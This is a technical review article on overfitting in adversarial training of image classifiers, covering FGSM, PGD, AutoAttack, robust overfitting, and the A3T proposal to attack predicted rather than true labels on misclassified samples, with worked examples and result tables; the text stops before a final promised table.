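# Overfitting in adversarial training and the role of misclassified samples

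## Adversarial training and the ways it overfits

Adversarial training is a method of making classifiers harder to fool. A classifier is a model that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. Small, deliberate changes to an input can make an otherwise accurate classifier give the wrong answer, even when a person would see no difference. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example. At each step of adversarial training, an algorithm alters the training samples to raise the model's error, then adjusts the model to label the altered samples correctly.

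Adversarial training works better than most alternatives, but it has two drawbacks. Adversarially trained models label ordinary inputs less accurately than models trained in the standard way, and much of the resistance to attack that they show on their training data disappears on new data. Papers describe both problems as overfitting, which generally means fitting the training data at the expense of performance on unseen data. But the two problems are measured separately, and what causes one may not cause the other.

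### Attacks and the training objective

Training a classifier means adjusting its weights θ to lower a loss ℓ, a number that is large when the model gives the true label y a low probability. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the input x to raise the same loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a cheap way of doing this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

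$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x), y)\right)$$

The gradient gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM uses only the sign of that rate, moving every pixel up or down by exactly ε, the perturbation budget. If the loss were a linear function of the input, no attack within the budget could do better, because a pixel with gradient g can add at most ε|g| to the loss and FGSM adds that amount for every pixel. A small colour image has some 3,000 pixel values, so these tiny contributions can add up to a large increase in the loss. In one of the 2014 tests, a neural network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered inputs, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

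Real loss functions curve, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x^t), y)\right)\right)$$

α is the step size, and Π is a projection that brings the input back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 255. Later papers write that budget as 8/255, and it has become the usual setting for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

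The same paper gave adversarial training its standard form as a min-max problem, which for n training samples comes to:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\theta), \qquad L_i(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta), y_i)$$

The set Δ contains every perturbation δ within the budget, so L<sub>i</sub> is the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can produce on sample i. The ℓ∞ norm, the most common choice, limits the change in each pixel to ε, while the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation that produces the highest loss on each sample (PGD only approximates it), and the outer minimisation updates the weights on the perturbed samples. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), gives a general algorithm that uses a label twice, once to steer the attack and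 once to compute the loss for the weight update. Plain adversarial training uses the true label both times, but the algorithm allows the two labels to differ.

This loop does not obviously solve the min-max problem, because the worst perturbation changes whenever the weights do. Mądry and colleagues justified it with Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient at an exact inner maximum is a valid direction for the outer problem. Real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, since they have kinks and only approximate maxima, so the support for the method is experimental. For individual images, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The loss on attacked training samples also fell steadily during training.

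In their experiments on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, FGSM cut a standard network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%, while adversarial training kept accuracy above 89% under every attack they tried. CIFAR-10 was harder. A wide network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with standard training but 87.3% with adversarial training. The adversarially trained network scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Training against FGSM alone at large perturbation budgets gave no protection against PGD.

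### What AutoAttack adds

Those last three scores come from one network, which shows that robust accuracy depends on the attack. A weak attack misses some perturbations that would fool the model, making it look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified PGD's fixed step size and the loss it usually maximises, cross-entropy, as weaknesses. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true label. When that probability is almost one, the gradient becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant has this effect without changing any predictions.

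AutoAttack, their remedy, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD on cross-entropy that shortens its steps when progress stalls;
- the same algorithm on a loss that rescaling cannot affect, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label;
- Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients.

A sample counts as robust only if all four AutoAttack attacks fail. One published CIFAR-10 model had an accuracy of 79.67% under the first attack alone and 40.22% under all four. For 48 of 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight. It has since become the common way to compare defences. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard,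 RobustBench, that uses it to rank more than 120 defences.

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. A failed attack does not prove that no successful perturbation exists, so even an AutoAttack score is an upper bound on true robustness. PGD scores need even more caution. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) cites evidence that attacks which maximise a stand-in for misclassification, including PGD, overestimate robustness. A lead of one or two points under PGD is therefore weak evidence that one training method is better than another.

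### Three meanings of overfitting

Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022) use "overfitting" in *A3T* to mean that adversarially trained models generalise less well than models trained in the standard way. In the CIFAR-10 results above, this is the drop in clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. This use of the word is loose because the comparison ignores training accuracy. A model can also do worse on clean test images because it fits its training images too weakly, which would ordinarily be called underfitting.

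Other authors use "overfitting" to mean the generalisation gap on attacked inputs, which is the difference between robust accuracy on training data and on test data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) distinguishes this gap from robust overfitting and connects it with the larger amount of labelled data that robust learning needs. In robust overfitting, training past some point raises robust accuracy on the training set but lowers it on the test set. A wide gap can exist without this decline if test accuracy levels off while training accuracy climbs.

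*Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Singla, Singla and colleagues, 2021) shows how far these measurements can diverge. It compares versions of the same network trained with different activation functions, the simple non-linear functions applied inside each layer. ReLU, the usual choice, has a sharp corner at zero, while SiLU is a smooth curve of similar shape. The table gives accuracies in per cent on CIFAR-10 for a perturbation budget of 8/255.

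| Measurement | ReLU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, training set, end of training | 82.46 | 56.15 |
| Robust accuracy, test set, end of training | 49.25 | 48.91 |
| Robust accuracy at the checkpoint chosen on validation data | 51.06 | 49.41 |
| Clean accuracy, training set, end of training | 98.90 | 85.79 |
| Clean accuracy, test set, end of training | 83.73 | 80.55 |

SiLU cuts the robust generalisation gap from 33 points to 7 and the late fall in robust accuracy from 1.8 points to 0.5, so there is much less overfitting by both measures. But its clean test accuracy is three points lower, so overfitting in the A3T sense is worse if standard training would bring both networks to about the same level. Robust test accuracy at the end of training hardly differs. Most of the narrowing came from lower robust accuracy on the training set, which does not make the model better. On CIFAR-100,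 a similar dataset with 100 classes, SiLU ended training with higher robust test accuracy (24.29% against 18.81%) and higher clean accuracy (52.65% against 51.58%).

Catastrophic overfitting occurs in training with single-step attacks such as FGSM. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes it as an abrupt collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks, from its peak to nearly 0%. The model has adapted to a weak attack, so the failure is visible even on the training samples under a stronger one. Robust overfitting is gradual and appears under the same attack used in training, but only on held-out data.

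### Robust overfitting and early stopping

The main evidence on robust overfitting comes from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), by Rice, Wong and Kolter. They ran adversarial training well past the point where others had stopped, on four image datasets: SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the much larger ImageNet. They trained each model against either ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks. The main CIFAR-10 run lasted 200 epochs (passes through the training data) and used a ten-step PGD attack. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

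Robust test accuracy jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first learning rate drop, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training set kept rising. The same decline in test accuracy appeared in every setting. Rice and colleagues report error rates, which the table converts to accuracies in per cent. Final robust values are averages over the last five epochs.

| Data and attack | Best robust | Final robust | Clean at best checkpoint | Clean at end |
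|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ | 61.0 | 54.4 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| SVHN, ℓ2 | 74.8 | 73.6 | 92.8 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 56.8 | 48.6 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 28.1 | 21.4 | 52.7 | 54.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ2 | 43.2 | 37.5 | 62.5 | 60.1 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 37.3 | 14.5 | 63.0 | 49.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 37.0 | 5.2 | 59.9 | 36.8 |

The ℓ∞ budget was 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet, and the ℓ2 budget was 128/255 outside ImageNet. The ImageNet rows deserve less weight because those runs continued from models that another group had released, the final scores fluctuated widely, and the paper gives three different values for the ℓ2 budget.

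The two clean-accuracy columns show that clean accuracy rose slightly in five of the eight settings while robust accuracy fell. Whatever causes robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 does not damage performance on ordinary images over the same epochs. An explanation of why adversarial training lowers clean accuracy therefore needs separate evidence before it can count as an explanation of robust overfitting.

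Standard training usually doesn't overfit in this way. Large networks can reach zero training error, in effect memorising the data, while their test performance generally keeps improving or holds steady. Practitioners therefore train for as long as they can. Doing the same in adversarial training lowered robust accuracy by 8.2 points in the main CIFAR-10 run.

The learning rate schedule alone does not explain the fall in robust accuracy, even though the fall closely follows the drop in the learning rate. Rice and colleagues tried several smoother schedules on CIFAR-10. These flattened the robust accuracy curve, but accuracy still declined late in training and peaked lower than with the abrupt drop. On SVHN, the decline began before any drop in the learning rate. Network size does not explain the decline either. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network raised the best robust accuracy to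 58.2% and the final one to 51.2%, which left a gap of 7 points.

Early stopping did help. It keeps the weights from the point where performance on held-out data was best. Setting aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images was enough to choose that point. A smaller network stopped this way reached 53.1% robust accuracy, against 53.3% at the best checkpoint of the run. Other standard remedies did less. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 51.2% with cutout (which masks a patch of each image), 50.9% with mixup (which blends pairs of images), and 47.0% with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Only early stopping combined with extra unlabelled images clearly beat early stopping alone, reaching 59.8%.

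Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the then-recent algorithmic gains over plain PGD training. TRADES, a method that balances clean against robust error, had reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a substantial advance over plain PGD training at the time. They found that this figure depended on early stopping, and that it fell to 49.4% when they ran TRADES to the end. Plain PGD training reached 57.7% at its own best checkpoint, with the same architecture and test attack.

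Rice and colleagues made their detailed comparison with TRADES, and they chose both checkpoints on test data, which inflates the results of both methods. The two methods were also nearly tied under AutoAttack, a harder test, where Croce and Hein measured robust accuracy of 53.42% for the early-stopped model and 53.08% for TRADES. The models clearly ahead of both in Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 results had used additional data or pre-training, which fits the one exception Rice and colleagues found.

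Later work has confirmed the pattern without settling its cause. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at epoch 108 of 200 and then declined. The decline was mild with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and grew more severe as the budget increased towards 8/255. They describe the mechanism as an open problem. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes robust overfitting as a central failure mode that is only partly relieved by early stopping and weight averaging, which uses the mean of the weights from many training steps. Early stopping limits the damage but does not show which samples or which part of the objective cause it.

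### Misclassified samples and the definition of an attack

The min-max objective is poorly suited to samples that the model misclassifies even before they are perturbed. Every epoch contains some of these samples. A network starts from random weights, so with ten equally common classes it initially misclassifies about nine samples in ten. The weights then change after each batch, and an update that corrects one sample can make the model misclassify another. Plain adversarial training also computes its loss only on perturbed inputs, so it improves predictions on the unperturbed versions indirectly.

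Adversarial training can end with many training samples still misclassified. In Singla and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs, final clean training accuracy was 98.9% for the ReLU network and 85.79% for the SiLU network. With 45,000 training images, that leaves about 500 misclassified samples for ReLU and 6,400 for SiLU. On CIFAR-100, the SiLU network still misclassified about 14,000. The SiLU network ended with far more misclassified samples than the ReLU network, but its robust accuracy fell less late in training. Comparing two networks with different activation functions cannot isolate a cause, and the final counts are weak evidence about earlier epochs. Still, the comparison does not support the idea that the number of misclassified samples alone drives robust overfitting.

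The objective attacks these samples like any others, although on a strict definition there is nothing to attack. Croce and Hein define an adversarial example only at a point that the classifier labels correctly: it is a nearby input that receives a different label. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, make the condition explicit. They compare a classifier f with a reference g, for instance human judgement, and require that the perturbation leave g's answer unchanged. A perturbation δ within the budget is then adversarial only if

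$$\ell_{0\text{-}1}(f(x+\delta), g(x)) - \ell_{0\text{-}1}(f(x), g(x)) = 1$$

where the 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. For a misclassified sample the second term is already 1, so the difference can be 0 or −1 but never 1. Suggala and colleagues class such a case as an ordinary classification error.

Definitions of an adversarial example differ in how they treat inputs that the model already misclassifies. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) sets out three common definitions, following Diochnos and colleagues (2018) in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*. If a model labels a picture of a cat as a dog, each definition applies differently. The first counts any nearby input that changes the model's prediction, so a perturbation that makes the model predict "cat" qualifies even though it corrects the mistake. The second counts any nearby input whose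 predicted label differs from the true label of the original, so the unperturbed picture already qualifies. The third counts any nearby input whose predicted label differs from that input's own true label, so the unperturbed picture qualifies here too. All three definitions agree when the model labels the original correctly and the perturbation is too small to change the true label.

In practice the gap stays hidden because training uses cross-entropy instead of the 0-1 loss. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so an attack can always try to raise it. Suppose a two-class model gives the true label of a sample a probability of 0.3. The sample is already misclassified, with a loss of about 1.2. An attack that lowers the probability to 0.01 raises the loss to about 4.6. The predicted label is still wrong, but the weight update now responds to a much larger error. Altinisik and colleagues object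 to attacking samples that are already misclassified, and argue that it is one cause of overfitting.

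## The claim that attacks on misclassified samples cause overfitting

Altinisik and colleagues, in a paper posted in 2022 and published in *Machine Learning* in 2023, attribute part of the overfitting to the direction in which attacks move misclassified samples. A classifier divides the space of possible inputs into regions, one for each label, and the decision boundary is where those regions meet. An attack moves a correctly classified sample towards the boundary and may carry it across. A misclassified sample is already on the wrong side, and the attack raises its loss by making the true label even less likely, which moves the sample away from the boundary and deeper into the region of the wrong class.

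The weight update then moves the model towards giving the displaced sample its true label, although most of its new neighbours belong to another class. A small model cannot fit both the sample and its neighbours, so it misclassifies some of them. A high-capacity model, one with enough adjustable weights to fit fine detail, can bend the boundary around the displaced sample and keep its neighbours on the other side. Test samples that fall inside the bend then get the wrong label. This argument concerns clean accuracy, and Altinisik and colleagues do not claim that it explains robust overfitting, which A3T models still show.

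An exact inner maximisation cannot lower a misclassified sample's loss, because the unperturbed input lies within the budget. That the decision boundary then bends around such samples is an empirical claim. A boundary bent tightly around them would label them correctly, so the model should eventually fit many of the samples it once misclassified. Singla and colleagues' ReLU network is consistent with this, since it ended up labelling nearly all its training images correctly. Their SiLU network is not, since it left thousands of training images misclassified even though its clean test accuracy was lower than the ReLU network's.

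Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, suggested that adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy by causing underfitting rather than overfitting. It reduced the clean accuracy of their ImageNet models by less than one percentage point, while earlier work on smaller problems had found a gain. They proposed that adversarial training acts as a regulariser, a restriction that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. This helps when labelled data are scarce. On a large dataset, where even the best models misclassify many training images, the restriction can raise training error by more than it narrows the generalisation gap, which lowers clean accuracy.

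Still, *Robust Alignment* (2026) describes an over-complicated decision boundary as a widely recognised cause of lost clean accuracy, and links it to the requirement that the model assign the same label throughout the perturbation budget around every sample. Researchers disagree about the role of hard samples. According to *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), several earlier works argue that models learn hard adversarial samples too little, and propose ways to learn them better. Altinisik and colleagues argue that one group of these samples should not be generated.

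### Attacking the predicted label

A3T changes only the label used to compute the attack. For samples that the current model classifies correctly, the attack raises the loss on the true label y, as in plain adversarial training. For misclassified samples, it raises the loss on the predicted label ŷ, which moves them away from the model's wrong prediction.

These two cases reduce to one rule. A correctly labelled sample has ŷ = y, so attacking ŷ is the same as attacking y, and the algorithm never has to check which samples are wrong. It attacks ŷ everywhere and trains on y:

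$$\delta_i^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta), \hat{y}_i), \qquad \min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^*), y_i)$$

One training step runs as follows:

1. Run the current model on the unperturbed samples in the batch and record the label ŷ that it gives each one.
2. Add a small random perturbation to each sample.
3. Take several PGD steps that raise the loss on ŷ.
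4. Compute the loss of the perturbed samples on their true labels y, and update the weights to lower it.

The first step adds little computation because it needs only one pass through the network, while each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass. The rule is also a case of Zhao and colleagues' general algorithm.

With two classes, the probabilities add up to one, so a perturbation that makes a misclassified sample's predicted label less likely makes its true label more likely by the same amount, which lowers the loss. Altinisik and colleagues acknowledge this and accept that it defeats the purpose of an adversarial sample. They reason that a model misclassifies a sample because nearby samples of the opposing class prevent it from fitting both. An easier version of the sample, nearer the boundary, should have less influence on the boundary's shape.

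That reasoning applies better later in training than at the beginning. An untrained network misclassifies most samples whether or not they have awkward neighbours, so A3T would start by attacking wrong answers on almost all samples. Standard training beforehand would avoid this, and Altinisik and colleagues do this in some of their experiments.

A3T also departs from the min-max form, because it uses one loss to choose the perturbation and another to train the weights. Danskin's theorem, which Mądry and colleagues used to justify plain adversarial training, therefore does not cover it directly. The training loss can even jump upwards when the model corrects a mistake. For example, suppose an attack on a two-class model can change the score by 0.2 in either direction. A sample just on the wrong side of the boundary has a loss of about 0.60 after A3T's perturbation, which pushes it towards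 the correct class. Once a weight update moves the sample just onto the right side, A3T perturbs it towards the wrong class instead, and its loss becomes about 0.80. The weight updates still push towards the true label in both cases, because they treat the perturbation as fixed. But a falling loss is a less reliable sign of progress in A3T than in plain adversarial training.

### Earlier attacks on the predicted label

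Kurakin and colleagues had recommended the same substitution six years earlier for a different reason. They trained an ImageNet classifier on FGSM images and found that, at an attack budget of 8, it correctly labelled 88.7% of attacked images but only 76.6% of clean ones. They called the cause label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute a single, predictable change to the image, and a network can learn to infer the label from that change. The effect disappeared with attacks that did not use the true label and with multi-step attacks, whose output is more varied.

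They advised researchers who evaluate robustness with a one-step attack not to use the true label, and to replace it, for instance, with the label that the model finds most likely. This recommendation had nothing to do with overfitting or misclassified samples.

An appendix to the same paper does report training on the predicted label. The table gives top-1 accuracy (the share of images for which the model's most likely label is correct) in per cent after 90,000 training steps. The scores under attack are for FGSM with the true label.

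| Perturbation used in training | Clean | Attacked, ε = 2 | Attacked, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 40.7 | 36.7 |
| FGSM on the true label | 74.9 | 79.3 | 83.2 |
| FGSM on the predicted label | 76.4 | 43.2 | 40.0 |
| One step towards a random class | 76.4 | 73.0 | 72.5 |
| One step towards the least likely class | 76.3 | 72.9 | 72.2 |

Label leaking inflates the attacked scores in the second row, so the last two rows are a better comparison. Training on the predicted label kept clean accuracy high but added only about three points of robustness, while a step towards some other class added more than 30. Kurakin and colleagues recommended the attacks in the last two rows for training, but did not explain why the predicted label worked so badly. The result is puzzling because FGSM on the predicted label is identical to FGSM on the true label for every image the model already gets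 right. It would be wrong to apply this result to A3T, which uses PGD, because none of the one-step training in Kurakin and colleagues' paper protected against multi-step attacks.

*PixelDefend* (2017) comes closer to A3T. It mainly proposes a way of cleaning up attacked images before classification, but it also trained networks adversarially for comparison. It used FGSM and the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps, and built both attacks from the model's predicted labels, again because of label leaking. The network trained on the iterative method reached 87% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 92% for standard training, and 32% under the strongest attack at a budget of 8. No matching network was trained on true-label attacks, so the experiment could not show whether using the predicted label reduced overfitting.

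The label-leaking argument is open to doubt. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even in networks whose training attacks never used the true label, and argues that it follows naturally from adversarial training with one-step attacks. It suggests that such training can reshape the loss until a step in the attack direction lowers it. If so, hiding the true label does not reliably remove the problem that Kurakin and colleagues wanted to solve. This does not affect the overfitting argument, which depends on where the perturbed samples lie.

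Two other methods attack the model's own output without choosing a single label. In *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training*, Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2015) look for the perturbation that most changes the model's predicted probabilities. They measure this change by KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions agree and grows as they differ. Training then penalises the change. Because the penalty needs no true label, the method also works on unlabelled data.

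TRADES, the method that Rice and colleagues compared with early stopping, has a similar attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived it by splitting robust error into two parts:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The first part is the error rate on unperturbed inputs. The second, the boundary error, is the share of inputs that the model labels correctly but that lie within the perturbation budget of the decision boundary. Misclassified samples count only toward the first part, which is consistent with the strict definition of an adversarial example.

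For two classes with labels +1 and −1, TRADES minimises the average of

$$\phi(f(x)\,y) + \max_{x'} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big)$$

where x' ranges over the inputs within the budget, λ sets the balance between the two terms, and φ is a loss that falls as its argument rises. The true label appears only in the first term, which uses the clean sample. In the second, the attack looks for an x' whose score disagrees with the score of x. With a linear model, this produces exactly the same perturbation as A3T, including on misclassified samples.

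TRADES trains the model to make the same prediction on a perturbed sample as on the clean one, even when that prediction is wrong. Altinisik and colleagues object that this reinforces incorrect predictions as much as correct ones. A3T instead trains the model to predict the perturbed sample's true label.

| Method | Target of the attack | Target for training on the perturbed sample |
|---|---|---|
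| Plain adversarial training | True label | True label |
| Virtual adversarial training | Model's output on the clean sample | Model's output on the clean sample |
| TRADES | Model's output on the clean sample | Model's output on the clean sample |
| A3T and the *PixelDefend* baselines | Predicted label | True label |

Both the attack and its combination with true-label training predate A3T. A3T adds the claim that this combination reduces overfitting, a geometric argument for that claim, and experiments to test it.

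Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which robustness reduces clean accuracy without any overfitting. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches at intervals of length ε. The best classifier on clean inputs makes no errors, but its robust error is 100% because an attack can push every input across a boundary. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, both on clean inputs and under attack. Minimising robust error therefore favours the second classifier, which lowers clean accuracy by 50 points. The example assumes perfect knowledge of the data, so the drop cannot come from too few training samples or a badly fitted boundary. Real image classes are surely better separated, but a drop in clean accuracy after adversarial training does not by itself show that the model has overfitted.

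### The theorem for two classes

Altinisik and colleagues prove their geometric claim for a linear classifier with two classes. Let f(x) = θ·x + b be the score, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and let the loss be logistic:

$$\ell(f(x), y) = \log\left(1 + e^{-y f(x)}\right)$$

The model predicts +1 when the score is positive and −1 when it is negative, so the boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. The distance from a point x to the boundary is |f(x)| divided by the length of θ. Theorem 1 concerns a misclassified sample x, and compares the perturbation δ₁ that standard adversarial training finds with the perturbation δ₂ that A3T finds. It states that A3T's perturbed sample is no further from the boundary:

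$$\frac{|f(x+\delta_2)|}{\|\theta\|} \le \frac{|f(x+\delta_1)|}{\|\theta\|}$$

The proof is short and uses only the triangle inequality. The signed score m = y f(x) is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one. An allowed perturbation can change the score by at most ρ, which for an ℓ∞ budget is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The loss falls as the signed score rises, so the standard attack lowers the score to its minimum, m − ρ. A3T attacks the opposite label, so it raises the score to its maximum, m + ρ.

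For a misclassified sample m is negative, so m and −ρ have the same sign and their sizes add up. The triangle inequality gives the rest:

$$|f(x+\delta_2)| = |m + \rho| \;\le\; |m| + \rho = |m - \rho| = |f(x+\delta_1)|$$

Dividing by the length of θ gives the theorem. The inequality is strict whenever the attack can change the score at all.

The proof in the paper's appendix contains two slips. It uses 1 − 2y for the flipped label, which is correct when y = +1 but gives 3 instead of +1 when y = −1. The formula would be right if the original labels were 0 and 1. The proof also reverses an inequality. Neither slip affects the theorem, because the proof above uses −y instead and reaches the same result.

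The theorem does not compare A3T's perturbed sample with the original one. A3T moves the sample closer to the boundary only if the budget ρ is smaller than 2|m|. With a larger budget, the perturbed sample ends up on the correct side, farther from the boundary than the original sample was.

Altinisik and colleagues illustrate both outcomes with the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 1, for which the score is f = x₁ + x₂ − 1. The point (0.4, 0.4) has true label +1 but a score of −0.2, so the model misclassifies it.

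| Perturbation | ε | Perturbed point | Score | Distance to boundary | Loss on true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | (0.4, 0.4) | −0.2 | 0.14 | 0.798 |
| Standard attack | 0.1 | (0.3, 0.3) | −0.4 | 0.28 | 0.913 |
| A3T | 0.1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Standard attack | 0.3 | (0.1, 0.1) | −0.8 | 0.57 | 1.171 |
| A3T | 0.3 | (0.7, 0.7) | +0.4 | 0.28 | 0.513 |

At ε = 0.1, A3T moves the point exactly onto the boundary, while the standard attack doubles its distance from the boundary. At ε = 0.3, A3T moves the point to the correct side, twice as far from the boundary as it started. The theorem still holds because the standard attack moves the point even further from the boundary. But Altinisik and colleagues' description of A3T's samples as maximally close to the boundary is not accurate in general, because the method lowers the loss as far as the budget permits, even if that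 takes a sample past the boundary.

The example also shows that displacing a sample can increase its influence on the model only by a limited amount. With logistic loss, the size of the gradient with respect to the score equals one minus the probability of the true label, so it can never exceed 1. It is 0.55 for the unperturbed point, 0.69 after the larger standard attack, and 0.40 after A3T. These differences are modest, so if standard attacks on misclassified samples do serious harm, the position of the perturbed sample probably matters more than the size of its loss.

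### More than two classes

The two-class argument can fail on most image benchmarks, which have ten or more classes. Making the predicted label less likely may raise the probability of a third class instead of the true one.

The following counterexample is a new calculation, not one from the A3T paper. The input is a single number x, and the three classes have scores of −x for the true class, 1 for the predicted class and x for a third class. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The attack starts at x = 0.3 with a budget of 0.2, so it can reach any point from 0.1 to 0.5.

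| | x = 0.1 | x = 0.3 (start) | x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of true class | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Probability of predicted class | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Probability of third class | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Loss on true label | 1.65 | 1.87 | 2.10 |

The standard attack maximizes the loss on the true label, while A3T minimizes the probability of the predicted class. Both move the sample to x = 0.5, which raises the loss on the true label from 1.87 to 2.10, so A3T offers no advantage here. A3T moves the sample towards the boundary between the predicted class and the third class, at x = 1, and away from the boundary between the predicted and true classes, at x = −1.

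With any number of classes, A3T's perturbation can never produce a higher loss on the true label than an exact standard attack, because that attack finds the highest possible loss. But the perturbation may produce a higher loss than the unperturbed sample had. A rule that directly lowered the loss on the true label would avoid this, and would give x = 0.1 in the example. With two classes, that rule is the same as A3T.

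How often this happens in practice depends on where the true label ranks among the model's predictions. If it is a close second, most of the freed probability is likely to go to it. If several other classes rank higher, as may often happen with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, there is less reason to expect A3T to help. The theorem covers only two classes, so it can't be used to settle this.

### The two-crescent experiment

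Altinisik and colleagues first tested the argument on artificial data with two classes, where it has the best chance of holding. The dataset has 1,016 points, which form one crescent per class in two dimensions and are then projected into 100 dimensions. They trained a network of 100 neurons on only 16 points per class so that overfitting would be easy to see. The first 100 of the 400 epochs used standard training, and the rest used either plain adversarial training or A3T, with a five-step PGD attack and a budget of 0.4.

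In the first version of the experiment, 20 runs for each method used the same 32 training points. After the standard phase, every network labelled 31 of the 32 correctly. The two methods treat correctly labelled samples identically, so when they first diverge, they differ only in how they treat the one misclassified point.

As predicted, A3T placed the perturbed samples between the misclassified point and the boundary, while plain adversarial training placed them further from the boundary, among the points of the other class. However, the final boundaries were very similar for the two methods, which weakens the claim that displaced samples bend the boundary. Each plotted boundary is an average over all the runs, which may have hidden some of the effect.

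The second version drew new training points for each of 50 runs. A3T averaged 83.6% accuracy, 1.2 points above plain adversarial training. The plotted boundaries also differed more. A3T labelled most of one class correctly, and the two methods did about equally well on the other. Both methods used the same training points within each run, so neither could benefit directly from a luckier draw. But the paper does not report how much the difference varied between runs, and with 32 training points that variation could be large. The gain is in the direction the argument predicts, though it is small for a setting chosen to make overfitting visible.

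The comparison also lacks an accuracy figure for a network that had only standard training, so it cannot show that plain adversarial training overfitted in the sense Altinisik and colleagues use. Earlier results on very similar data give reason to doubt that it did. Miyato and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on 16 points from two crescents, also placed in 100 dimensions, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Adversarial training was one of the two best remedies for overfitting they tested, with much lower test error than dropout or a penalty on large weights. However, they tuned the settings of each method, including the perturbation size, whereas Altinisik and colleagues fixed the perturbation size at 0.4.

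## The claim that misclassified samples need more weight in training

Two years before A3T, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, started from the same observation that the strict definition of an adversarial example leaves out samples the model already misclassifies, but they drew a different conclusion. Their method, MART (Misclassification Aware Adversarial Training), attacks misclassified samples in the usual way and adds a penalty that weighs most on them. MART is meant to improve robust accuracy and A3T mainly clean accuracy, so both could succeed at their own goals.

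### Retraining with one group of images treated differently

Wang and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10, using ten-step PGD and a budget of 8/255. The network labelled 87% of the clean training images correctly. The other 13%, about 6,500 images, became the misclassified set, and an equal number of correctly labelled images served as a comparison. They then retrained the same network several times, each time changing the treatment of one set and keeping ordinary adversarial training for all other images. The table compares the resulting robust accuracy on the test set, under twenty-step PGD, with that of ordinary adversarial training.

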